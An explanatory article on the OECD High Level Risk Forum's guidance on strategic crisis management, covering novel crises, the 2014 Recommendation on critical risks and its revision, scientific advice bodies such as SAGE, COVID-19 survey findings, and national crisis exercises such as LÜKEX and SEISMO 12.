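# The OECD High Level Risk Forum on Strategic Crisis Management and Novel Crises

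## The Forum and its distinction between familiar and novel crises

The High Level Risk Forum is a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which governments compare how they prepare for risks of national significance, from earthquakes and pandemics to terrorist attacks. Since 2012, part of its work has dealt with crises that no existing plan fits. It advises governments to build ways of responding that do not depend on predicting the specific disaster.

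The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. Its founding convention dates from 1960, and its members are mostly wealthy democracies. It runs no emergency services and cannot direct those of other bodies. Its influence comes from research, comparisons between countries and many agreed standards. The OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them not legally binding. It attributed their high level of implementation to the evidence behind them, adoption by consensus and periodic reviews. This is the OECD's assessment of its own work, and it covers instruments on subjects as varied as export credits and tractor testing.

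The Forum's main instrument is an OECD Recommendation. The OECD (2026) describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that the countries that sign up to it, called Adherents, are expected to do their best to carry out. No court enforces it, and countries face no penalty for failing to comply. The main check is a progress report every few years. For the second report, on critical risks, the OECD drew its evidence from surveys carried out between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders therefore rely a good deal on governments' own reports to judge compliance.

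### How the work developed

The Forum grew out of earlier OECD work on large disruptions. In 2011 the OECD published *Future Global Shocks*, a study of severe events that spread through the connections between economies, and set up the Forum under its Public Governance Committee the same year. Officials take part alongside risk managers from private firms, think tanks and civil society groups, according to the preamble of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014). At the Forum's 13th meeting, according to the OECD's summary, delegates did a joint exercise in horizon scanning, an organised search for weak signs of threats that nobody yet monitors. They also discussed disinformation during crises and how AI adds to the risks facing critical infrastructure.

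Crisis management became a separate strand of work on 28 June 2012, when the OECD and the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the staff office of the Swiss government, held the first in a series of workshops in Geneva on how agencies handle a crisis together. Forty people attended from 12 OECD countries, universities, companies and international organisations. Charles Baubion of the OECD secretariat drew on their discussions in the OECD's *Strategic Crisis Management* (2012), a paper for the Forum's meeting that December. The OECD published a revised version in 2013. Baubion identified five matters for governments to attend to and offered them as possible material for common principles: the national framework for crises, the role of expertise, leadership, the management of large response networks, and international cooperation.

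On 6 May 2014, the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted common principles in a Recommendation that the Forum had developed. The case for it was partly financial. A background note to the French text, the OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur la gouvernance des risques majeurs* (2014), puts the damage from natural and man-made disasters at close to $1.5 trillion over a decade in the OECD countries, Brazil, Russia, India and China. The Recommendation covers the whole cycle from prevention to reconstruction, and only Part V is about managing crises.

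The OECD expanded this strand of work into a book, *The Changing Face of Strategic Crisis Management*, published on 7 December 2015. The book covers early warning, sense-making (working out what an emerging crisis is), crisis communication, social media and strategic crisis management exercises, and proposes practical guidance for governments. Its premise is that crises have changed and that governments need ways of handling both traditional and new kinds. Baubion's 2012 paper had already set out this premise and the reasoning behind it.

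### What makes a crisis novel

Several recent events prompted the rethink: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the SARS and H1N1 outbreaks, the Indian Ocean tsunami, Hurricane Katrina, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe and the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Baubion sees three differences between the new crises and those of the past. The new ones are unexpectedly large. They are also unprecedented, at least in the memory of the people managing them, or else they combine known events in an unusual way, an idea Baubion credits to a presentation by D. Leonard. Finally, they are transboundary, a term from an article by the crisis researchers Ansell, Boin and Keller. They spread across national borders, or across the boundaries between agencies, economic sectors, levels of government, and public and private bodies.

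Japan's disaster of March 2011 has all three features. The Tohoku earthquake caused a tsunami, which flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out power to its reactor cooling systems. Japan then had to manage a nuclear accident on a wrecked coastline. The country had long experience of earthquakes and tsunamis and had invested heavily in prevention, but its risk managers were not ready for one event setting off the next. The effects also crossed organisational and national boundaries. Rescue services, nuclear engineers, a private utility and the central government had to act together, and the British government convened its scientific advisory group for emergencies in response to the accident.

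Baubion does not say whether a crisis needs all three marks or only one. Hurricane Katrina did most of its damage in one country, so spread across national borders cannot be a requirement, and the storm must qualify because of the confusion between city, state and federal authorities. Read that loosely, the third mark fits almost any large emergency. The more useful test is whether existing plans fit the crisis.

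A conventional crisis can become novel as it develops. It can turn transboundary and, in the extreme case, become what the OECD calls a global shock, a rapid-onset event with severely disruptive consequences on at least two continents. Baubion expects such shocks to become more damaging, for reasons that come largely from *Future Global Shocks*. Travellers carry viruses further and faster. Global supply chains run through a few concentrated points, so a failure at one can spread through the whole system. Growing cities concentrate more people and property in exposed places. Privatisation and decentralisation have left many governments with less direct control over the utilities and infrastructure they would need in a crisis.

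### Two sets of methods

At eight points in the handling of a crisis, Baubion sets the traditional method beside the one for novel events.

| Task | Familiar crisis | Novel crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each sector studies its own hazards, mostly from past events | One national assessment covers all hazards, looks ahead for emerging threats and changes often |
| Emergency planning | A plan for each scenario | Capability-based planning (means of response that serve many kinds of crisis) and a network of responders |
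| Training | Drills that test plans and procedures | Exercises that practise improvisation and let agencies get to know each other |
| Activation | An early warning system triggers a prepared plan | Strategic foresight picks up weak signs of an uncommon crisis |
| Picture of events | Reports from the field track how the crisis develops | Experts from several disciplines first work out what is happening |
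| Response | Standard operating procedures under a chain of command | Coordination of a large network of agencies, firms and volunteers |
| Leaders' public role | Facts about the crisis and the response | Meaning-making (an account of what the crisis means, beyond the facts) |
| Ending | Services stand down and a review improves the procedures | Leaders mark the end formally and rebuild trust by explaining their decisions |

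Mexico's earthquake plan shows how much governments can decide in advance with traditional methods. Mexico's government considers the country's most important threat to be an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 in the Guerrero gap, a stretch of fault that threatens Mexico City. Its 2011 plan sets up 14 working groups, names the agency that coordinates each one and specifies the orders that the president would give to the army and navy. Governments cannot write this kind of plan for a crisis that nobody has described, and Baubion questions whether even Mexico's would be enough if the earthquake struck.

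Baubion calls the new methods "a complement to existing capacities" because governments still need plans for ordinary floods, storms and earthquakes. Traditional methods handle these well. Forecasters can predict a tropical cyclone's track five days ahead, and in Mexico City or Japan a few seconds' warning of an earthquake can be enough to save lives and stop critical industrial plants. A government that let such systems decay for the sake of flexibility would be worse off.

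Keeping both sets of methods creates problems, though. Baubion concedes that conventional preparation breeds routine and makes people less able to think beyond it. The two approaches also differ on who should act first. Under the principle of subsidiarity, local services respond and call for help when they can no longer cope. In a transboundary crisis, Baubion wants central government involved from the earliest moment. These rules conflict in the first hours, when officials are least likely to know which kind of crisis they face. Baubion argues that laws and institutions should settle the trade-off in advance, but does not specify when each rule should apply. He also lists finding public finance for "the unknown" among the problems that a national framework has to solve.

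### Black swans and neglected warnings

People often call such crises "black swans". Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularized the term in *The Black Swan* (2007), defines it as an event with three properties: it lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterward construct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb adds that whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer, since a turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher.

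Baubion's paper does not use the term, and neither do the Recommendation's definitions or its part on crisis management. The nearest phrase is in the Recommendation's preamble, where the Council describes *Future Global Shocks* as concerned with "unlikely or unforeseeable disruptive events of high magnitude". The distinction between "unlikely" and "unforeseeable" matters because a national risk assessment can list an unlikely event with a low probability but cannot include an unforeseeable one.

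A crisis is novel in Baubion's sense if it is new to living crisis managers, even though a geologist or a historian may have known about the danger. It need not be a black swan in Taleb's sense. The 2011 disaster was at least partly a novel crisis of this kind, since earthquakes and tsunamis were among the best-known hazards in Japan.

COVID-19 is a clearer case of a threat that governments foresaw but prepared for badly. The 2014 Recommendation defines critical risks as the threats and hazards that matter most strategically, given their likelihood and the national significance of the disruption they would cause. It sorts them into sudden events, gradual events and steady-state risks such as organised crime, and gives a pandemic as its example of a gradual event. The OECD's second progress report, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, finds that COVID-19 revealed "a clear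 gap" in the use of risk analyses to decide where money for prevention and preparedness should go. Governments had the analyses but did not base their spending on them, so more imagination would not have closed the gap.

The distinction matters because a neglected risk requires stockpiles, a budget and an official accountable for the plan, while an event that nobody could have anticipated requires general-purpose capabilities. Many crises call for both, including COVID-19. Governments had expected a pandemic, but it also exposed how fragile the supply chains for certain essential goods were. A leader who calls such a crisis a black swan ignores the question of who was warned and how they responded.

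### What the Recommendation asks for, and its revision

Part V of the Recommendation contains four calls on governments. The first is to establish strategic crisis management, meaning the work of top leaders and central government rather than that of emergency services on the ground. Following Baubion's order of priorities closely, the Council recommends that governments start with standard procedures, emergency plans and regular drills for known hazards, then add flexible resources for "novel, unforeseen and complex events", and arrange for experts from different disciplines to help make sense of incomplete information.

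The second call concerns leadership, early detection and sense-making. It includes joint exercises across agencies and countries, funding for early warning systems, and the preparation of crisis cells, small teams that can assemble quickly to set out options for leaders. Under the third, which concerns scale, one authority should be in charge of drawing together resources from ministries, companies, universities and voluntary organisations, whose equipment should be compatible. The fourth concerns recovery after the emergency. Governments should balance quick repairs against long-term investment, reduce vulnerability to the next event, and spend reconstruction money openly enough to guard against corruption.

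Part V sets no spending levels, deadlines or minimum performance standards. That probably made consensus easier, and it leaves each government wide discretion over how much flexible capacity is enough.

The OECD is revising the text and put a draft out for public comment from 13 January to 14 February 2026. Its stated reasons are the lessons of COVID-19, more frequent and intense extreme weather, hybrid threats (hostile acts that mix means such as sabotage, cyberattack and disinformation), weak supply chains and the growing role of digital technologies. The draft keeps the main commitments of 2014 and arranges them around five elements: a whole-of-society approach to all hazards, a process for assessing risks and closing gaps in capability, risk reduction together with security of supply, the capacity to adapt to unanticipated national crises, and accountability with continuous learning.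 The progress report goes a little further, suggesting that an updated text could cover the opportunities and risks of emerging technologies.

The Public Governance Committee must approve the revised text before it goes to the Council. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Council has adopted it. Ministers who met on 3 and 4 June welcomed a new Recommendation on quantum technologies, but the published outcomes (OECD, 2026) do not include the revised Recommendation on critical risks. The Council also adopts instruments at other times of the year, so it may have adopted the revision separately. If it has not, the 2014 text remains in force.

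## Planning for the unforeseen and making sense of it

The OECD's advice on preparing for unforeseen events begins with the way a country compares its risks.

### From risk scores to capabilities

While each sector studied only its own hazards, governments found it hard to compare hazards or to see how one might trigger another.

The OECD Council's Recommendation defines a national risk assessment as a product or process that collects information and assigns a value to risks at the national level, so that governments can set priorities and compare courses of action. The main example in Baubion's 2012 OECD paper is the Dutch assessment, part of a national security strategy dating from 2007. Independent experts worked from scenarios, under a steering committee of ministries, businesses and intelligence services. They scored each scenario for likelihood and impact, using the same ten criteria,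 tied to the country's vital interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological safety, and social and political stability. They gave low and high estimates and looked five years ahead. Groups of officials and experts then asked what the country would need to prevent or limit each risk, and used the high estimates to decide what capacity to build. Parliament received a report every year.

Such scores let ministers compare a flood with a terrorist attack. But even for hazards on the list, planners can treat one scenario as representative of a whole class, as they did with influenza and pandemics.

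Capability-based planning makes preparation less dependent on any one scenario. Planners identify tasks that recur across many scenarios, then fund the people and equipment to carry them out. A flood, a chemical leak and a long power cut all require officials to move people, shelter them and keep hospitals supplied. The Council calls the means to perform such a task a "core capability". Baubion adds less tangible ones: shared communication systems, leaders with practice in improvising, and emergency units free to act outside a strict hierarchy.

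Planners can use a scenario to work out how many beds or pumps to buy, but they have no obvious point at which to stop building a general capability, and spending on it is hard to defend in a budget. That may be one reason governments have been slow to adopt the method. In the concluding chapter of its second progress report, the OECD finds that most national strategies take an all-hazards approach, but that most Adherents have not set out and developed the core capabilities that major disasters commonly require.

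### Why early warning can miss a new crisis

An early warning system measures something, sets a threshold, and triggers an action when the measurement crosses it. Baubion describes Korea's system, which drew on satellite and radar images, flood and earthquake monitors and motorway cameras, and connected 34 organisations. It could send evacuation instructions to people's mobile phones. Korean authorities later used an integrated system of this kind to convene the national disaster headquarters for the Pohang earthquake of 2017 and the east coast wildfires of 2019.

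Somebody has to choose all three parts in advance, but a new crisis may first appear in something that nobody measures, or in a measurement that nobody on the spot knows how to read. The OECD's *Scientific Advice During Crises* (2018), a report by its Global Science Forum in partnership with the High Level Risk Forum, gives the example of Ebola in West Africa. The first patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. Several investigations failed to reach a firm diagnosis because the region had never had Ebola. By the time the health ministry shared information abroad, in March 2014, infected people had already carried the virus into Liberia and Sierra Leone. The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300. The chapter that covers this case, *Transnational scientific co-operation in crises*, also gives a milder example from Korea, where doctors were slow to diagnose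 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS) in 2015, although specialists in the Middle East knew the disease well.

Leaders can also be unsure how to respond even when a threat is detected. Space agencies and weather services watch for coronal mass ejections, bursts of magnetised plasma from the sun that can reach Earth 17 to 24 hours after detection. According to one prediction in the OECD's *Barriers and challenges for transnational co-operation around scientific advice*, a repeat of the largest recorded solar storm, in 1859, would cut power to 20 to 40 million people in the United States for 16 days to two years. Few leaders know what a warning of such a storm means or what to do before it arrives.

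In horizon scanning, analysts from several disciplines look for weak signals, without a threshold, and consider what each might become. In a working paper for the OECD, Joshua Polchar proposes looking for these signals in patents and crowdsourced forecasts, and using generative AI to help. Analysts then trace the possible consequences of a threat, examine how one risk might affect others, and include these risks in scenarios of different futures. Polchar's paper supports the OECD's newer framework on emerging critical risks.

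The weak point in this approach is the step from detecting a threat to acting on it. When an early warning system crosses its threshold, officials carry out a plan, but a weak signal only gives them a reason to argue. Baubion accepts that scanners must find ways to convince leaders, and the Council recommends that scanning results feed directly into timely decisions, but neither explains how to do this. A wide search will also turn up many threats that come to nothing, and a leader who has spent money preparing for several of them may ignore the next warning.

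Political opposition can end this kind of work before it is tested, as it did with a US Defense Department project. The department planned a market in which about 100 traders from universities and think tanks would each receive $100 to bet on events in eight Middle Eastern countries, including coups and terrorist attacks. The prices would have pooled the traders' scattered knowledge. In 2003 senators denounced the plan as gambling on terrorism, and the department dropped it.

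### From signals to a decision

Once a crisis has begun, the task becomes sense-making. The OECD Council defines this as the capacity to understand the nature, magnitude and impacts of an emerging crisis, how it might evolve and which core values of society it threatens, and to clarify the uncertainties about each. A situation report that counts casualties and ambulances covers only part of this, because it is written as if everyone already knew what kind of event they were dealing with.

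The process begins with signals from monitoring networks, local services, companies and the public. Experts from several disciplines interpret these signals. Ideally, the government has listed the experts in advance so that nobody has to search for them in the first hours. A crisis cell then turns their interpretation into options and tries to reduce the uncertainties, and leaders choose among the options. New information can restart the process. According to the OECD's *Scientific advice in crises*, another chapter of the 2018 report, sense-making lasts hours or days for some storms and floods, and weeks or months for a new disease.

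Governments need a range of expertise because important information may lie outside government. When ash from an Icelandic volcano spread over Europe in 2010, meteorologists could track the cloud, but officials needed data from engine manufacturers to judge whether aircraft could fly through it. A new disease is harder still, because public agencies and universities each hold part of the evidence and may give competing advice, whereas government scientists hold most of the data on floods and storms and follow standard procedures.

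Large volumes of information can become a problem when leaders cannot tell what matters. Governments have invested heavily in data since the pandemic. Britain set up a National Situation Centre to combine official and commercial data feeds. Poland expanded its system for tracking COVID-19 cases and hospital beds to cover refugee flows and fuel reserves, which shows that a tool built for one crisis can be adapted for others. The OECD finds that Adherents have become better at collecting data but still need to get better at analysing it, and that acknowledging and communicating uncertainty remains a challenge.

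Leaders may also distrust good advice, or experts may hesitate to give it. Baubion argues that trust takes time to build and that experts need to know their legal liability beforehand. Scientists who fear prosecution have reason to stay away or to hedge until their advice is useless, a problem that gained wide attention when Italy tried seismic experts over their advice on the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

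### The British scientific advisory group

The United Kingdom's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is Baubion's model for organising this. It meets when a crisis needs decisions across government, notably when the Cabinet Office, in consultation with the prime minister, activates the crisis committee, COBR. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has authority over the group and brings in experts to suit the event. These experts can form sub-groups, commission research and, in complex emergencies, see intelligence material. SAGE gives COBR papers on how the crisis might develop and on technical options and their advantages and drawbacks, and sends representatives to explain them. The group stands down once cross-departmental decisions are no longer needed, and a review of its performance begins. Before 2012, it had met for the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the volcanic ash cloud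 and the Fukushima accident.

SAGE's *About us* page (2024) describes its advice as a cross-disciplinary consensus on scientific matters only. Ministers weigh it against economic, social and wider environmental evidence. This division is sensible because scientists have no mandate to decide how much schooling is worth giving up to reduce infections. But SAGE therefore covers only part of sense-making as the Council defines it, and someone else has to identify the values at stake. A consensus can also hide disagreement that ministers need to know about, unless the advisers state how confident they are.

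COVID-19 exposed the risk of relying on one channel of scientific advice. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, an article from the University of Stirling, finds that when ministers claimed to be "guided by the science" they meant their own scientists. They formed strong relationships with key advisers, relied on evidence from SAGE, and ignored or excluded many other sources. Early policy closely followed the advice, so the problem in this case was the narrow range of experts consulted rather than distrust of them. *Science Advice in a Crisis*, a report by the British think tank the Institute for Government, draws on interviews with officials and SAGE members and concludes that ministers must use and communicate scientific advice better or risk repeating their mistakes.

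The OECD described this trade-off two years before the pandemic. A central body such as SAGE responds quickly, gives leaders one clear point of contact and is easier for foreign governments to deal with. But it is also a single point of vulnerability, and it alone checks the quality of its work. In countries with dispersed systems, including the United States and Germany, several agencies examine the same data and can catch each other's errors, but their contact with central government is slower and more confusing. Most countries combine the two approaches.

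During the pandemic, Austria tried a broader membership in its GECKO commission, which combined scientists with experts from interest groups and other organisations. The government could therefore draw on practical and social knowledge as well as epidemiology. The commission usually advised the government every two weeks and published its assessments, so outsiders could see the advice. The OECD presents GECKO as a good example but gives no evidence that it improved Austria's decisions.

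### Making sense of a crisis across borders

Even a good national system may lack the knowledge that a crisis requires. Britain's 2014 floods were a domestic crisis, but officials needed Dutch expertise to deal with them. In a regional outbreak, each country may understand the disease and still need its neighbours' data. No country can make sense of a new global pandemic alone. When a disaster abroad endangers a country's citizens or assets, its foreign ministry needs scientific advice too.

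The Fukushima accident of 2011 combined several of these problems. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission could not keep giving the cabinet timely, coherent advice, and the government and the plant's operator did not share enough information with each other. The US and British governments turned to their own scientists. The US embassy recommended that Americans leave the area near the plant, while Britain told its citizens they did not need to leave areas outside the official exclusion zone. Japanese residents could read foreign advice online, and it influenced what they did. Governments may have good reasons for reaching different decisions, but if they do not share the science behind them, the public cannot tell whether the decisions differ because of the evidence or because some governments are more cautious.

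Often the data exist but are not shared. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, researchers needed samples to establish whether the virus caused microcephaly, in which babies are born with abnormally small heads. Brazilian law prohibited researchers from sending genetic material, including blood samples, abroad. Scientists elsewhere also tended to hold back results until a journal had published them. Leading research funders and health bodies did not promise to share Zika data as openly as possible until February 2016, nine months after Brazil confirmed its first infection. Governments may also withhold data for fear of economic damage or for reasons of national security.

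The OECD's *Improving the use of science advice in international crises* makes 13 recommendations, including permanent national mechanisms for scientific advice, with dedicated funding, and a short list of contact points that countries share with each other. The OECD also wants governments to treat international science networks as part of their crisis infrastructure and give them access to emergency funds. Informal contacts between researchers can work before a crisis is serious enough to activate a treaty. The OECD does not ask countries to adopt identical procedures, since advice from an unfamiliar kind of body may carry less weight at home.

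This evidence comes from a fairly small group. The OECD's *The current landscape and project design* describes a survey of 18 countries and the European Union, and a 2017 workshop of 50 scientists, policymakers and crisis managers. Both focused on health and environmental hazards. The organisers struggled to find the right people to answer the survey, and treated that difficulty as a finding. If researchers with months to search could not identify a country's contact for scientific advice, a foreign government would hardly do better during a crisis.

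### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 tested all these methods at once. The fullest comparison is the crisis chapter of the second progress report, the OECD's *Developing adaptive capacity in crisis management by co-ordinating resources across government*. Its main figures come from a 2022 questionnaire that 27 countries answered. The OECD's landing page for the whole report puts the number at 34 without explanation. The larger number may include countries that answered only a separate survey on infrastructure. Governments were reporting on their own performance after the event, and on either count some Adherents did not answer.

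Before COVID-19, 24 of the 27 responding countries had pandemic plans based on their risk assessments. Most of these plans assumed an influenza pandemic. About a third of respondents (eight or nine countries) found the provisions for isolation, quarantine and vaccines less useful than more general ones, such as arrangements for communication within government and with the public. The OECD suggests this may be because the plans assumed influenza. The plans also seldom covered travel restrictions, the screening of travellers or the repatriation of citizens, which the OECD calls surprising because international health rules address these matters.

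Both that pattern and the way governments filled the gaps favour capability-based planning. Nearly all Adherents moved quickly in early 2020 to expand remote medical consultations, which most had previously restricted. Britain and the United States let final-year medical students work in health services. Of the 27 respondents, 20 reported having powers to commandeer private resources in a crisis, powers the Recommendation does not mention. None of these measures depended on the type of virus. The evidence shows that governments used flexible powers, but there is much less evidence of how well they worked, and respondents had great difficulty monitoring the effects of their measures.

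In 2022, after two years of the pandemic, 24 of the 27 countries reported having arrangements to mobilise specialists from several disciplines. This figure does not show how many had such arrangements when the first cases appeared, and many governments had to create advisory bodies during the crisis. The OECD concludes that some countries still lack robust mechanisms for mobilising expertise.

Critics of the idea of novel crises can point out that the pandemic revealed a gap between governments' risk analyses and their spending. On this view, governments needed to buy masks, find second suppliers and pay for spare production capacity, all of which cost money even in years without a pandemic. The OECD accepts much of this and sees the same difficulty in the gas and fuel shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

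The OECD argues that recent crises have taken unfamiliar forms even when the risk was known, which adds to the uncertainty about what to do. The trouble with using influenza-based plans for COVID-19 gives this some support. But the choice of influenza was itself a failure of assessment. SARS in 2003 and MERS in Korea in 2015 were both coronavirus outbreaks, and a government could have tested its plan against a similar disease without predicting COVID-19. Every disaster also differs from its planning scenario in some way, so an appeal to novelty is convincing only if it specifies which difference caused the harm.

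Neglect better explains the missing supplies, while novelty better explains at least some of the trouble with quarantine and vaccine plans. The survey cannot show which did more damage. If unfamiliar features were a large part of the problem, governments should have been studying them more. The OECD found that fewer respondents than in 2016 supported public research on specific emerging risks, or research and modelling on the links between risks. Its concluding chapter gives no numbers for either decline, and part of the change may be due to differences in who responded, since the 2016 survey covered 34 countries according to Marsh McLennan's *Assessing global progress in the governance of critical risk*. The OECD's first progress report had called for more attention to both subjects.

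## Leadership, exercises and coordination across agencies and borders

Experts can work out what a crisis is and set out the options, but someone with authority then has to choose, explain the choice and answer for it later. Eric Stern, a crisis researcher at the Swedish National Defence College and the University of Delaware, described this work in *Strategic Crisis Management Exercises* (2014), a paper for the Forum's meeting that December. The paper drew on a workshop held in Geneva that June and on his earlier research with Arjen Boin and others.

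### Five tasks for leaders

Stern lists five tasks for leaders: sense-making, decision-making and coordination, meaning-making, accounting for their actions, and learning. Leaders experience a crisis as a series of "what do we do now" problems, several of which may arrive together, and the solutions depend on organisations they do not control. They have to account for their actions before, during and after the crisis, and should expect questions about why nobody prevented it, why the country was not better prepared, why messages went astray and whether the response was fair. In Stern's view, learning has only just begun when officials finish a "lessons learned" document, because the organisation still has to change.

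These tasks can conflict. A leader who expects a hostile inquiry has a reason to wait for better evidence, but the emergency may require a decision within the hour.

### What meaning-making adds to the facts

Ordinary crisis communication covers what has happened, who is affected and what the emergency services are doing. In a novel crisis, leaders may not know the cause or the likely course of events, and the public wants more than a status report. Baubion's 2012 OECD paper describes meaning-making as a narrative that answers public expectations and appeals to society's values. After a terrorist attack, for example, a prime minister who explains why the country will keep its public places open is doing more than reporting facts such as casualty figures and road closures. Leaders' actions also contribute to meaning-making, and Stern includes showing empathy, apologising and taking part in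 mourning among the things leaders should practise.

Baubion suggests that a crisis cell keep a few officials away from the press and the rush of events to prepare this message. The message is meant to reduce public uncertainty, so that responders can work, and to persuade people to trust the government when trust may have fallen sharply.

Persuasion is risky because later facts could contradict a reassuring story and make people feel that the government hid part of the crisis or its own failures, which Baubion warns is when trust suffers most. Baubion also wants responders to give the public one clear message, which helps people who need instructions but makes it harder to admit that experts disagree. According to the OECD, inconsistent official messages about whether masks worked were one cause of resistance to wearing them during COVID-19. A single firm message would probably have helped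 only if it had left room for the evidence to change.

On social media, a leader's version of events competes with everyone else's from the first minutes of a crisis. Crisis managers therefore have to monitor social media as well as post on it, so that they notice useful reports and false rumours. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had opened a Twitter account only a few months before the 2010 ash cloud, and stranded passengers made it the organisation's busiest crisis channel. According to the OECD, the employee who ran the account had to brief the crisis manager and the staff who dealt with traditional media. Stern adds that citizens can also use social media to organise help on their own. Governments still need radio and other older channels, because a disaster can knock out the telephone and data networks.

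### How an exercise for leaders differs from a drill

A drill checks whether staff know the plan and whether the equipment and the plan work, and organisers correct the procedures afterwards. An exercise for a novel crisis has no plan to check, so leaders have to improvise under stress with people they may hardly know. According to Baubion, the feedback after a strategic exercise of this kind mostly concerns how well participants understood each other's roles, agreed on priorities and adapted.

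The Forum's two papers differ on what exercises test. Stern quotes British government guidance that exercising "tests procedures, not people", whereas Baubion writes that strategic exercises should test people rather than structures. Baubion's description seems closer to what happens when a minister has to improvise in front of colleagues, and it helps explain why some leaders avoid exercises.

Stern sets out the choices that organisers face:

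| Design choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or testing | Whether the exercise builds skills or looks for weaknesses to repair |
| Participants | Peers or a mixed group; a leader with a few advisers or with other levels of the organisation | Peers swap good practice easily, while mixed groups learn how others work |
| Realism | Low to high | A brief, abstract scenario suits experienced people with little time; a detailed one needs long preparation |
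| Interaction | Mostly discussion, or bargaining between players and teams | Lively interaction makes up for a less elaborate scenario |
| Course of events | Closed or open | In an open scenario decisions change what happens next, so organisers need experts on call |
| Roles | Talking about the crisis, or acting in a real or invented role | Role play gives practice in the work itself |
| Setting | Real, invented or a disguised past case | An invented country avoids political offence |
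| Time | Real or compressed | Real time creates pressure; compressed time shows the whole course of a crisis |
| Technology | Paper handouts to computer simulation | Software allows remote play and anonymous comments, often at a higher cost |

Stern says an exercise's purpose should determine its format, but in practice the format also depends a good deal on how much time leaders have. This is partly why the Swiss Federal Chancellery's Rapid Reflection Exercises use short, simple scenarios.

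Lack of time is only one obstacle to exercises for leaders. Some leaders think they need no practice because, as officials often told Stern, they "manage crises every day". Others fear that they will do badly or that a choice made in an exercise will set a precedent. When leaders do attend, subordinates may keep quiet and evaluators may soften their criticism. Organisers also tend to write scenarios for the emergency services, so ministers have little to do but watch.

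Stern suggests several simple remedies for facilitators, such as asking leaders to criticise their own performance first, giving the harshest comments in private and bringing in recently retired officials as peers. Participants often "fight" a scenario by calling it unrealistic, so Stern recommends building it from a real but little-known crisis with the names changed. Organisers can reveal the real crisis afterwards and compare the players' choices with what happened. Stern reports that leaders like these scenarios, but their popularity doesn't show whether the same leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

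Private firms have their own reasons to avoid exercises. Taking part may reveal a company's weaknesses to its regulator, expose trade secrets, damage its reputation or create legal liability. If organisers invite one firm from an industry, its competitors may complain of favouritism. Governments can sometimes make participation compulsory, though Stern expects them to rely mostly on corporate responsibility and a business case. Firms with serious weaknesses to hide are probably the least likely to volunteer.

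### LÜKEX and SEISMO 12

Since 2004 Germany has run LÜKEX, a series of national exercises that test how the federal government and the states would manage an exceptional crisis together, according to *LÜKEX*, a brochure from the federal civil protection office (BBK). Baubion describes an exercise every two years, each with a cycle of 16 to 18 months. Organisers introduce the scenario to staff in table-top sessions at their normal workplaces and then simulate the crisis. Political authorities, relief organisations, scientists and infrastructure operators take part. The BBK's *Guideline for Strategic Crisis Management Exercises* (2011) provides for a questionnaire, an evaluation workshop and a final report. Scenarios up to 2011 included a power cut, a pandemic and the 2006 football World Cup.

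*Drills and exercises for IT crisis management*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), classifies LÜKEX 2011 as a "strategic command exercise", in which crisis staffs discuss and decide on measures but nobody carries them out. A full-scale exercise would send rescue workers into the field.

Switzerland held the SEISMO 12 exercise near Basel in May 2012. The scenario was a repeat, at magnitude 6.5 to 7, of the earthquake that destroyed much of the city in 1356. TagesWoche's *Preparing for a seismic disaster* gives the imagined toll as up to 6,000 dead, 30,000 missing and more than 60,000 injured. Baubion reports 1,600 participants and notes that organisers prepared for knock-on effects such as a nuclear accident.

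The OECD's 2015 book, like Baubion's 2012 paper, contained a box on the German and Swiss exercises. The OECD later replaced the book's entire box through a corrigendum that gives neither the new wording nor the reason. Other sources support the main figures from 2012. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR, 2012) reported that more than 1,600 civil servants and military personnel took part in SEISMO 12. Stern also describes LÜKEX as biennial. The only source for the cycle of 16 to 18 months is the 2012 paper. Baubion mentions only Swiss and German participants in SEISMO 12, whereas TagesWoche describes it as an exercise between three countries.

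Swiss organisers designed the Rheintal 06 exercise to see whether authorities had followed the recommendations of a 1993 earthquake exercise, and they intended to repeat such exercises every five to seven years. EBP (2024), a consultancy, reports plans for a large earthquake exercise in 2028, also to check whether everyone has carried out the agreed measures. It would take place 16 years after SEISMO 12, although Switzerland has held large exercises on other subjects in between.

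One of these exercises combined a possible radioactive leak, a terrorist attack in Geneva and hostage-taking at the United Nations. According to Swissinfo, the Federal Chancellery reported poor coordination, no shared understanding of the situation and too much trust in unreliable information. An exercise that exposes such weaknesses is probably more useful than one that everybody passes.

### Who had practised before the pandemic

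Before COVID-19, 22 of the 27 countries that answered the OECD's 2022 questionnaire offered crisis management training to decision makers. By the time of the survey, all of them did, though the same chapter elsewhere says "nearly all". These figures only show that governments offered training, and leaders may not have taken it up.

Before COVID-19, 68% of respondents had exercised their pandemic plans. Senior civil servants and technical experts took part in almost all the countries that held exercises, but ministers took part in only two-fifths of them and heads of government in fewer than a third. When the pandemic came, the head of government and the health minister generally chaired the crisis committees, so many of the people in charge had not taken part in an exercise.

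Most exercises focused on coordination within government and decisions about national measures. Fewer than half of respondents had practised communicating those measures to the public, and fewer still had practised obtaining scientific advice. Just under half had invited companies and civil society groups. Trade unions were the least represented, and the OECD suggests that their members could have warned of the hardships that health, transport and supermarket workers later faced. The OECD does not compare results between countries whose leaders had and had not practised, so the case for exercises still rests mainly on expert judgement.

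### Response networks and the chain of command

In a large crisis, a government needs people and equipment from many organisations, most of which do not take orders from the centre. Baubion wants governments to build a network of agencies, firms and volunteers before the crisis, with shared aims, compatible equipment and leaders who know each other. Central government should join early. The network should also be able to grow by using national reserves and agreements to lend fire crews or utility workers to a neighbouring region.

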